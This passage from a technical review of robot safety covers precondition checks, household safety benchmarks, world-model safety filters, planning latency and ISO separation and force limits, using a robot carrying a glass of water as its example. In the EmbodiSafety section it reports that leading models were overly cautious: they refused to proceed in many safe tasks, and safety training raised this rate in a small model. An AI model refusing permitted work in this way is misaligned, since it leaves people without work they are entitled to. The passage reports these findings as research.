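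All three systems also tend to act when a check does not clearly pass. Pre-VLA executes the best of the rejected chunks, the Verify-Backtrack Loop pursues a goal if its readiness is unclear, and the computer-use check lets an action through if the model's output is neither yes nor no. For a robot with a secure grip on a full glass, holding still and looking again is the better default.

Suh and colleagues mostly omit separate checks after an action, because the check before the next action will detect whether the last one failed. This approach also suits software better than physical actions, since in the glass example the next check may come after the water is already on the floor.

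### Why a check can miss the problem

A fact can change between the check and the action. If a check takes 1.5 seconds, the person at the table has time to put a phone on the spot that was free when the check began. The Verify-Backtrack Loop repeats the check after a change of state, which helps only if the robot notices the change. It makes sense to check stable facts early, such as the table's height, and to keep checking for hands and new objects until the gripper opens.

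The camera image may also fail to show whether a precondition holds. Many depth cameras send out infrared light and measure what comes back, but glass bends and reflects it, so the measurements are wrong or missing and an empty glass on the table can be recorded as free space. DeLTa instead uses a neural network trained to estimate depth from a pair of ordinary images. The robot's own arm, or the glass it is carrying, can also block the view.

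Sometimes a planner misses a hazard that is visible in the camera image. When Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the visible objects, the share of hazards that Gemini 2.5 Pro identified before planning rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. Having models first describe the scene in words did not help, and it made results worse for most models.

Finally, CAPE and DeLTa can check only the preconditions that someone has defined for each skill, and the relevant one may be missing. A definition of "place" may require a free spot but include no condition about the laptop beside it, which a spill would ruin. A language model can suggest such conditions from general knowledge, but it must do so in time to prevent the damage.

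### Precautions in simulated households

IS-Bench tests whether planners take precautions at the right moment. It contains 161 simulated household scenes with 388 hazards, such as a bottle of oil on a stove that the robot has to switch on. About a quarter of the precautions must come before the risky step, like moving the bottle. The others come afterwards, like turning off the stove. The simulator checks each safety condition at the relevant moment, so wiping a plate after putting an apple on it counts as a failure, even though the final scene looks fine.

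Lu and colleagues gave the planners one of three prompts: a general reminder to consider safety, an instruction to list the risks before planning, or a statement of the exact safety conditions. The table shows the results for three models from 2024 and 2025.

| Measure and model | General reminder | Listing risks first | Exact conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions taken before the risky step, GPT-4o | 16.7% | 44.8% | 94.1% |
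| The same, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 62.9% | 100% |
| The same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% | 51.7% | 91.2% |
| Tasks completed safely, GPT-4o | 33.8% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| The same, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| The same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.8% | 33.8% | 66.3% |

With the general reminder, these models took 82–91% of the precautions that come after a risky step but less than a third of those that come before. A planner can often work out from its own record that it has left the stove on, but to move the oil in time, it has to detect the bottle and predict the danger. Missing an earlier precaution matters most when the outcome is irreversible, because no later step can make up for it.

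The third column shows that the models could usually follow a precaution once they knew about it, so most of the difficulty lies in listing the right preconditions. Listing the risks first helped, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed, safely or not, fell from 81.3% to 53.8%.

The precaution rates include only hazards that the planner reached, so a planner can have a high rate even if it completes few tasks. One smaller model took every precaution before a risky step when it had the exact conditions, but it completed fewer than 2% of the tasks.

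*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tests planners on 150 household tasks, some with misleading surroundings or harmful instructions. In one task, the robot must make toast and then turn the toaster off, but the bread is already in the toaster. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on the 100 tasks set in VirtualHome and the 50 based on BEHAVIOR-100, another collection of household activities. The critic is a stronger language model that reviews an attempt before the planner tries again.

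| Planning method | Success, VirtualHome | Safety, VirtualHome | Success, BEHAVIOR | Safety, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 10% | 8% | 32% | 32% |
| One step at a time | 42% | 24% | 60% | 58% |
| One step at a time, with reasoning and a critic | 54% | 38% | 78% | 74% |

Only 13% of the complete plans for VirtualHome could run. Planning one step at a time probably helps because the planner receives the result of each action before choosing the next. But the critic's feedback comes after a full attempt, and by then a robot in a real kitchen might already have broken something.

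Sadhu and colleagues judge safety by the final state, so a plan could put food on a dirty plate, clean up afterwards and still pass. Their results therefore give little evidence of whether a planner takes precautions in the right order.

### Results with newer models

Newer work also tests the check separately from the planner. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses the 59 IS-Bench tasks that include precautions before a risky step and tests whether a model can tell at each step if the next action is safe. In one task, the robot has to move a blender out of the sink before cleaning it because of the electrical risk. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro on a similar question about single household actions.

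*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that includes the newest models. In each situation, a model has to choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking for information or continuing under safety constraints. It also has to name the risk and give a suitable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 got everything right in 56.1% of the 1,092 single-image tasks and 61.5% of the 540 image-sequence tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 55.8% and 57.2%.

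These figures are not comparable with those from IS-Bench. Cui and colleagues score single decisions about artificially generated images, and the answers have no consequences. The list of possible responses also hints that something may be wrong.

The constrained tasks come closest to testing precondition checks, because the goal is acceptable but the robot has to take precautions. In the image sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the wrong type of response in 30.9% of these tasks. It misjudged the risk in 7.1% of the rest, and its handling was inadequate in 20.2% of those that remained. Overall, it got about 51% of the constrained tasks right. The scoring is lenient, since an answer needs to cover only half of the expected constraints. A robot that checks for a clear spot but not for a hand could pass and still hurt someone.

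When Cui and colleagues tested models with less information, the stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse without the earlier images. It scored 57.4% on the sequences when it saw every image and 43.1% when it saw only the last one. A robot may also need to remember things it can no longer see, such as a phone that the person has put down behind a fruit bowl.

Most of the leading models' errors were overly cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded in only 3.4% of the image sequences that called for a precaution, a question, a refusal or human help, but it failed to proceed in 42.1% of the safe ones. Extra safety training made a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, more cautious. The rate at which it wrongly proceeded fell from 23.2% to zero, but the share of safe tasks in which it did not simply proceed rose from 47.4% to 71.9%.

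## Simulating a step before executing it

A robot can meet every precondition for a step, such as finding a clear spot on the table and holding the glass securely, and still spill the water by moving too fast. To prevent this, the robot's software has to predict what a motion would do before the robot makes it.

Most systems that simulate a step before executing it follow the same loop. The software proposes one or more motions, predicts the result of each and scores the results. The robot then executes the best motion, changes it, or rejects them all and does something safer. For example, the software could compare three speeds for lifting a glass of water, predict a spill at the highest speed, and choose the middle one. By contrast, Pre-VLA scores a motion without predicting its result, and CheckVLA makes its predictions while the robot is already moving.

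### Physics simulators and learned world models

A physics simulator uses the laws of motion to predict the result of a step. It needs the shape, mass and friction of every object, and an error in any of these can make the prediction wrong. Simulators work best with rigid objects that someone has measured. For a full glass of water, the simulator would also need the water level and a good model of how the water moves.

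Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, consider current simulators inadequate for modelling things such as liquids. Their test case was a robot lifting an open bag of Skittles. They argue that even if the robot could see every sweet, it would be extremely hard to write equations for how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect each other.

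A world model learns to predict outcomes by training on recordings of robots, so nobody has to measure the objects. Some world models output video, while others predict only a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the camera images. But a world model can be badly wrong about anything its recordings don't cover.

Early planners based on language models used ordinary simulators. In *CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote plans for mixing cocktails and making pizza. The software simulated several motions for each action, such as taking a bottle with the left or right hand, from above or from the side. It ranked them by how well they avoided collisions and the robot's joint limits. If every motion failed, GPT-4 received a message that could include what had failed, why, and how to fix it, and it wrote a new plan.

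In the cocktail tests, only 5.7% of the plans could run without any correction. Simple rules, such as freeing a hand before grasping something, raised this to 34.8%. When the language model also received the reason for each failure and could replan up to five times, every plan could run, but about 13% of these plans still had the wrong ingredients or otherwise missed the goal. GPT-4 took about 31 seconds each time to answer the two planning queries.

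CoPAL had a rule against pouring into a full glass. But its simulator scored motions only for collisions and joint limits, so a motion that spills water from the glass could still pass.

### Calculating when failure becomes unavoidable

Predicting one step ahead is not enough to prevent a failure, because the failure may become unavoidable before it is visible. The replay experiments described earlier found such points of no return after the fact, while reachability analysis tries to calculate them in advance.

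It starts with a margin ℓ(*s*), which is positive if the state *s* is acceptable and negative if the failure has happened. The value of a state is then

*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))}

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The value *V* is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach in one step. That next value is defined the same way, so *V* is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If *V* is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

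Suppose a robot drives towards a table at 0.9 metres per second. The margin is its distance from the table, and a negative margin is how far past the edge it would have gone if the table weren't there. Full braking cuts its speed by 0.3 metres per second every tenth of a second. In a simplified calculation, it covers 6 cm in the next tenth of a second and 3 cm in the following tenth, and then stops.

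| Margin when braking starts | After 0.1 s | After 0.2 s | After 0.3 s | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 6 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 5 cm | −1 cm | −4 cm | −4 cm | −4 cm |

At 5 cm the robot has not touched anything, but it can no longer avoid the collision. A monitor that checked only the current distance would detect no problem.

The result depends on which actions the robot may take. Full braking would spill water from a full glass, so a robot carrying one has to brake more gently and start much earlier than it would with empty hands. If it can slow down by only 0.1 metres per second every tenth of a second, it needs 36 cm to stop, instead of the 9 cm it needs under full braking.

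### Learning to avoid a spill

For a spill there is no simple margin like the distance to a table. Nakamura and colleagues learn one from images instead, in a system they call a Latent Safety Filter. Building it takes four steps:

1. People label recorded camera images as safe or failed, for instance because sweets are lying on the table. A classifier learns from these labels to output a positive margin ℓ(*z*) for a safe latent state *z* and a negative one for a failure.
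2. A world model learns from the recordings how each action changes the latent state.
3. A learning program practises inside the world model, without moving the robot. It learns the value *V*(*z*) of each latent state and a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value.
4. When the robot is working, the filter predicts the state that would follow from the task policy's next action. If the value of that state is above a threshold ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over for that step.

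The value equation has the same form as before:

*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of E[*V*(*z*′)]}

E is the average over the possible next states *z*′ under the world model. During training, Nakamura and colleagues use a slightly altered version, (1 − γ)ℓ(*z*) + γ min{…}, with γ below 1, because it guarantees that the equation has a single solution. In theory the threshold ε could be 0, but they set it to 0.3 on the physical robot to leave some room for numerical errors and delays.

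The first test of the idea was in simulation, where a robot arm had to pick up a green block standing between two red ones without knocking either of them over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but the value function had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

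The table shows the results from 50 starting positions. SQRL is an earlier filter that estimates the risk of future failure and blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen limit.

| Filter | Safe success | Red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 10% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 5% | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

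Halving SQRL's risk limit stopped the robot from finishing most attempts and prevented few additional failures. With the Latent Safety Filter, the robot finished more attempts and failed less often, although a block still fell in one attempt in five.

For the physical tests, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 sequences of a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. A person controlled it in the other 300, lifting the bag safely in 150 and spilling it in 150. Deliberately causing failures to collect training data is practical with sweets, but not with objects that can't be replaced, such as heirloom glasses.

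The filter had to correct a policy that picked the bag up by the wrong end. The policy was trained on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it had no examples of spills. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 lifts. Three of those spills lost a single Skittle each, and the worst lost 24% of the contents. With so few lifts, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%, but the reduction in severity is hard to attribute to chance.

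The filter also did not interfere with good behaviour. A well-trained policy dropped one Skittle in 15 lifts both with and without the filter. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed sideways swings, and did nothing when the person held the bag by its open end.

Because the filter acts at the last moment, its corrections can be abrupt enough to spill a full glass. It switches completely to the action that the safety policy rates safest, even if a smaller change would be enough. Each new kind of failure also requires a new value function.

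### Confident predictions about unfamiliar situations

Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter outside its training data, which contained only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. It also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth, but it failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's. With the classic M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it.

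The M&M's bags were stiffer and more like paper. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised them as similar to the Skittles bags, but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. Whether a bag spills depends much more on its stiffness than on its colour. Similarly, a filter trained with tumblers might handle a blue tumbler well but misjudge a wine glass.

For irreversible actions, the most dangerous error is a wrong prediction that a motion is safe. If the world model wrongly predicts that the water will stay in the glass, the filter lets the motion through, and nothing else in the loop will stop it.

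The direction of the error depends on what is missing from the recordings. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from a simulated car's training data, the filter became too cautious: it treated positions as hopeless if the car could escape only by turning right. In a more dangerous case, described in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the recordings never showed the car entering a forbidden area. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter using this prediction would let the car drive straight into the forbidden area.

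### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Seo and colleagues responded by making the filter avoid situations in which its world model is unreliable. Their system, UNISafe, checks whether the recordings support the predicted change from one state to the next. Checking only whether a predicted state looks unusual would miss errors like the false prediction about the car, which looked normal.

Several small networks, five in the tests with robot arms, each predict the next latent state and how much it could vary. If they all predict the same wide range of outcomes, the result is random but the recordings cover it well. If their predictions differ from each other, the recordings probably contain too little about this action in this situation. The uncertainty *u* measures only this disagreement:

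*u* = *H*(average of all predictions) − average of *H*(each prediction)

*H* measures how spread out a prediction is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that all the networks agree on.

The new margin is min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}, where ε is now a limit on the uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the robot has failed or if *u* exceeds ε, so an unfamiliar situation counts as a failure in the value equation, just as a spill does. The safety policy therefore learns to avoid both in advance.

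For a test with a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues set the limit ε much as CheckVLA sets its alarm threshold, using 30 recordings kept out of training. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps within ε. Like CheckVLA's guarantee, this one limits unnecessary interventions in familiar situations but not missed failures.

On the physical robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 motions that had each made the tower collapse. They gave the original filter a stricter threshold to make the comparison fairer. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, compared with 8% for the original filter. Because the replays included only motions that had caused a collapse, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would block good ones.

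A larger simulated test does show that. A robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and rebuild the stack, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

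UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the original filter, but it intervened many more times and left some attempts unfinished. The last row shows why it matters to separate randomness from missing knowledge. The simpler measure, which does not separate them, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

Sometimes even the safety policy's action leads to an unfamiliar situation, so Seo and colleagues added a rule that the robot should then halt and ask a person for help. Halting doesn't help if a glass is already slipping. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of a block didn't trigger the rule, but a scene that looked very different did.

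A low *u* doesn't prove that a prediction is right either, because the networks can agree and still be wrong, and they are separate from the world model whose errors they are supposed to detect. The Jenga tower also had the same arrangement of blocks throughout. UNISafe can recognise a different arrangement as unfamiliar, but it can't yet protect a tower built that way.

### Choosing among predicted outcomes

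These filters learn to recognize one kind of failure from labelled images, but a person in a kitchen cares about many things. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) describes FOREWARN, a more flexible system that chooses between motions using a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images).

FOREWARN separates predicting what a series of motor commands will do from judging the result because these are different tasks. A world model predicts the outcome of each motion the policy proposes, and the vision-language model only judges those outcomes. The world model outputs latent states, which an ordinary language model cannot process, so an added layer converts them into the kind of input the language model normally receives for words. The researchers train this layer and the language model, Llama 3.2, together to describe and compare the outcomes, and they leave the world model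 unchanged.

The policy might propose holding the glass by the rim, around the middle or from below. None of these grips would spill the water, so a filter trained only on spills would not distinguish between them, but the robot should keep its fingers off the rim if the person at the table is about to drink. FOREWARN can choose only from the motions that the policy proposes, so the robot also needs the option of doing nothing if all of them are bad. If the world model wrongly predicts that the glass stays upright, the vision-language model evaluates an outcome that won't happen.

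### Searching for the bad outcome

Even a good world model can mislead a robot that looks at only one prediction. If someone drops an open bag of coffee beans from high above a table, the beans may or may not spill. A video world model can generate both outcomes from the same starting image and motion, depending on the random seed. If one video in 20 shows a spill, a robot that generates ten videos will see no spill about 60% of the time.

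*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for a spill instead of waiting for one to appear by chance. The world model generates a video, and a vision-language model estimates whether it shows a described event, such as "the coffee beans spill". The score is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no". The software then adjusts the numbers from which the world model starts generating, to raise the score, and produces another video. In the tests with robot arms, it did this ten times.

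Without limits, this search would produce nonsense, because a video model can show almost anything if its starting numbers are strange enough. STRESSDREAM therefore keeps them statistically similar to ordinary random noise. In principle, a robot can then choose its motion by the worst plausible result:

*a*\* = the action *a* that minimises [max over ε of *C*(video from *a* and ε)]

Here ε stands for the starting numbers and *C* for the score of the bad event. Lowering the bag close to the table is better than dropping it from a height, because even the worst plausible video of the lowering shows no spill.

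Seo and colleagues tested this on six tasks, including pouring coffee beans, carrying open bags and stacking blocks. For each of 100 recorded failures, they gave the world model only the starting images and the robot's motions. Random sampling revealed 54% of the failures, and the steered search revealed 94%.

All 100 recordings were failures, so these figures don't measure false alarms. Individual scenes provide some evidence about them. The search produced no spill from a closed coffee bag or an open bag of sticky sweets, both of which were unlikely to spill. It also rarely predicted impossible failures in a simple driving simulation with known random effects, unless Seo and colleagues removed the limits on the starting numbers.

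They then used the search to improve the VLA π0.5. For each task they had 40 successful demonstrations, some of which had succeeded partly by luck. They gave a demonstration a tenth of the normal weight in training if the steered search found a plausible failure for it. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71% over 20 attempts per task. It also did better than a version trained on the same demonstrations with equal weights.

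The search shows that a spill is possible, but not how likely it is. A robot that rejected every motion with a possible bad outcome might never pick up the glass. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by giving risky demonstrations less weight, which makes the policy more likely to choose safer motions without ruling out the others.

STRESSDREAM also can't find failures that its world model has never learned. A driving model trained without collisions did not produce any, even when Seo and colleagues steered it towards one. They trained the manipulation model on 100 to 250 extra recordings per task, including failures. UNISafe keeps the robot away from situations its world model doesn't cover, while STRESSDREAM finds outcomes that the model covers but rarely generates.

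### How long the prediction takes

On a powerful graphics processor, generating one driving video took one to two minutes, and steering one through 20 rounds took about half an hour. STRESSDREAM is therefore too slow for a robot to use before every movement, but developers can use it to train and test a policy in advance.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares how long planning takes with two world models on the same graphics card. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts latent states, and Cosmos generates video. The robot receives an image of the goal, such as a cup in its final position. The software samples actions at random, predicts the result of each, keeps those that come closest to the goal, and samples again around them. After ten rounds, the robot executes one action, which moves its hand by at most about 13 cm, and then plans again.

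V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action and Cosmos took four minutes, although V-JEPA 2-AC simulated 800 actions per round and Cosmos only 80. Each prediction took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 milliseconds with Cosmos. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took over an hour with Cosmos. The success rates come from ten attempts per task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
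| Moving the hand to a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasping a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasping a box | 20% | 20% |
| Picking up and placing a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 50% | 0% |

The faster model also performed better here, partly because it could compare more actions. But it scored actions only by how close the predicted result came to the goal image, and it looked only one action ahead. A robot planning this way could spill water while moving the glass quickly towards the table and receive no penalty for it. Looking further ahead is harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

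Systems from 2026 are much faster, but most of their published times don't measure how long it takes to compare alternative actions. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) turns a video model into a policy that generates a chunk of actions, a predicted result and an estimate of that result's value together, in 0.61 seconds on one H100 processor. On a physical two-armed robot, the arms paused for 0.95 seconds before each two-second chunk. To compare alternatives, the system generates eight chunks on eight processors, predicts three outcomes for each, and makes five value estimates per outcome. These 120 estimates come after the actions and outcomes have been generated, so a full comparison must take longer than generating a single chunk.

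*Faster-WAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, which learns to predict both images and actions. It takes 129 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 502 for the earlier Fast-WAM and nearly 11 seconds for LingBot-VA. This is fast enough for frequent replanning, but it covers only the time to choose a motion, not to predict and compare the results of several. UNISafe checks a proposed action, and its world model and uncertainty estimate together take less than 0.1 seconds. It is this fast because it predicts only one step and has already learned the long-term consequences in training.

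A robot can therefore use slow and fast predictions at different moments. Before it lifts the glass from the counter, 16 seconds of planning only delay the task. But once the glass starts to slip, it may leave the robot's fingers in about a second and a half, and a prediction that takes 0.61 seconds uses more than a third of that time.

Waiting for a prediction can also cause failure when something else in the scene is moving. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) tests robots grasping a moving object. The robot normally starts moving on a rough plan while the software predicts where the object will be. When the researchers made it stand still until planning was complete, its success rate over 300 trials fell from 83% to 50%.

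## Plan changes and stopping near people

Because an injury can't be undone, engineers in industry add safety functions to protect people rather than relying on a robot's planner. These are simple, separately tested controls that measure something, such as the distance to the nearest person, and slow or stop the robot when the measurement crosses a limit. The planner can choose any steps within these limits and revise the plan after a stop, but it can't override the stop.

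The main rules are in ISO 10218, a two-part standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2016, ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes two main methods for a robot that moves by itself:

- Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before anyone reaches it.
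- Power and force limiting allows contact with a moving robot but keeps the force and pressure below a limit for each part of the body.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes both methods from ISO/TS 15066 and makes the formula for the separation distance binding, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026). The limits for 29 body regions are still in an informative annex, but the binding text refers to them and requires the firms that install robots to measure contact forces. The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which makes sense because an arm holding a knife is far more dangerous than the same arm holding a sponge. ISO/TS 15066 remains in use alongside the new edition, and the robot manufacturer Universal Robots says in *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* that it will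 eventually become a separate standard.

None of this formally covers the robot with the glass of water. Part 1 excludes consumer products for the home, and ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults from Part 2. A separate standard, ISO 13482, deals with robots outside industry. But the physics of stopping is the same in a kitchen, so the industrial calculation is still a useful guide.

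### Why the planner does not decide when to stop

One reason is the reliability required of safety functions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, those of most industrial robots must reach performance level d or safety integrity level 2, which both correspond to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Lower ratings are enough only if the arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 25 cm per second.

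A planner consulted every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. To match the rating, it could make at most one dangerous mistake in 360 million decisions. In the tests by Cui and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 proceeded without added caution in 3.4% of the image sequences that called for it. Even if only one decision in ten thousand involved such a hazard, a planner with this error rate would make dangerous mistakes about a thousand times more often than the rating allows. The comparison is rough, because the ratings mainly concern equipment faults and Cui and colleagues used artificial images, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter.

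The other reason is time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that engineers must use worst-case computing times when they calculate the separation distance, and allow for hardware faults. A planner on a remote computer may have no guaranteed maximum response time, because a network can delay its answer indefinitely. In factories, separate equipment does the monitoring. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe it as the job of external observer systems built into the robot's workplace.

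### Calculating the protective distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance between a person and a moving robot at which the robot can still stop in time. With the two measurement errors combined into one term, the formula is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

The symbols mean the following:

- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot. If the system doesn't measure it, engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.
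- *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person.
- *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake.
- *T*ₛ is the time the robot needs to brake to a stop, and *B* is the distance it covers while braking.
- *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

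The first term is usually the largest, because the person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop. The table compares this robot with an identical one that has to wait two more seconds for a planner to decide to stop.

| Contribution | Safety function decides | Planner takes 2 s longer |
|---|---|---|
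| The person walks | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84 m |
| The robot moves before braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 2.1 = 2.10 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total, before *C* and *Z* | 0.89 m | 6.09 m |

Each additional second a robot takes to decide adds 2.6 metres to the distance it must keep from people. Few kitchens are six metres long, so a robot that waited for its planner before stopping could hardly ever move while someone was in the room.

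Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, applied the formula to a real arm with a top speed of 1 m/s. The arm took 0.43 seconds to stop, which gave a distance of 1.17 metres. When their system measured only the person's distance from the arm's base, they had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres. Tracking individual body parts with a depth camera avoided this addition, but the camera and its software did not have a safety rating.

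Faster reactions shorten the distance a robot must keep from people, though published examples can be optimistic. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of 0.236 metres, before allowances for the sensors, for an arm that moves at 5 m/s and reacts in 4 milliseconds. This assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels only 5 cm while braking. If it slowed at a constant rate, it would travel 25 cm, and the required distance would be about 0.44 metres.

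### Limiting the force of a contact

A robot that has to hand someone a glass or set one down next to them can't always stay 0.89 metres away. Power and force limiting lets it come closer at a lower speed. The standard distinguishes an impact, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, which traps it.

For an impact, Svarny and colleagues calculated the highest permitted speed as

*v* = *pA*/√(μ*k*)

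Here *p* is the pressure limit for the body part, *A* is the contact area and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ is 1/(1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ), where *m*ₕ is the mass of the person and *m*ᵣ is the moving mass of the robot. For a blow to the chest over 1 cm², with a pressure limit of 240 newtons per cm², the speed limit was 0.50 m/s. The arm was set to 0.42 m/s to be safe. The speed limit depends heavily on the shape of the contact surface. If a corner reduced the contact area to a quarter, the speed limit would fall to about 0.13 m/s.

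The specification doesn't permit a moving robot to strike the head. Svarny and colleagues therefore tested an arrangement in which the arm slowed down when any part of the upper body came near and stopped only when the head did. It completed a simple pick-and-place task faster than the other arrangements they tested. The force limits also don't cover every way a robot can injure someone, since an arm that moves too gently to leave a bruise can still pour boiling tea on a person.

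### How much separation monitoring slows a robot

In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (2022), Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues measured the slowdown with 48 people. Each person sat at a table putting small parts into boxes while a light robot arm moved cubes from one side of them to the other. The arm continuously adjusted its speed to its distance from the person. With the study's settings, the speed formula allows about 1.27 m/s at one metre and 0.53 m/s at half a metre, and the arm must stand still at 20 cm.

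The arm took 20.0 seconds on average to move a cube when it kept to a fixed path, and 11.8 seconds when it recalculated its path 20 times a second and could go around the person. Without a person present, the two versions work at about the same speed, so the fixed-path arm spent at least 41% of its time slowing down and waiting. The participants were in the way for seconds at a time, though, and Tusseyeva and colleagues point out that waiting can be quicker than a detour if someone only briefly blocks the path.

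Factories usually can't adjust the distance so finely. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied cells in which a laser scanner monitors a fixed zone around the robot. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but people just walking past keep entering it, and each time the robot has to stop and restart. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder.

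To find a better size for the protective zone, researchers recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed these movements against each possible zone. They then picked the zone that would lose the least total time to stops and reduced speed. In one cell, this reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two working cells. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from just two cells and the underlying data are confidential. It also measures only the productivity recovered by improving the zone, not the full loss from separation monitoring.

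Bajrami and colleagues cite larger gains from a controller by Scalera and colleagues that recalculates the safety zone while the robot moves. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed implementation of ISO/TS 15066. However, researchers typically validate such controllers in simulation or in a laboratory with a single arm. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. Changing an approved safety design means repeating the risk assessment, which helps explain why some robots stay slower than they need to be.

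### When stopping causes harm

Under separation monitoring, standing still counts as safe, but hard braking can spill a full glass. As the glass slows down, the water surface tilts, and the water at the front rises by roughly *ra*/*g*, where *r* is the radius of the glass, *a* is the deceleration and *g* is 9.81 m/s². At the worked example's deceleration of 3.3 m/s², the water in a glass with a radius of 3.5 cm rises by about 1.2 cm, and sloshing can briefly raise it further.

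If the water is 5 mm below the rim, the robot can brake at no more than about 1.4 m/s² without spilling, and sloshing would lower that limit. Stopping from 1 m/s at that rate takes 0.71 seconds and 36 cm, and the protective distance grows from 0.89 to 1.76 metres. Or the robot can keep the original distance and drive at about half the speed. Avoiding a spill matters much more with hot tea than with water, because a hard stop that prevents a harmless bump could scald the person.

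How the robot stops also matters. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column shows how each category applies to the glass.

| Category | What happens | With the full glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brakes stop the arm abruptly, so it probably spills |
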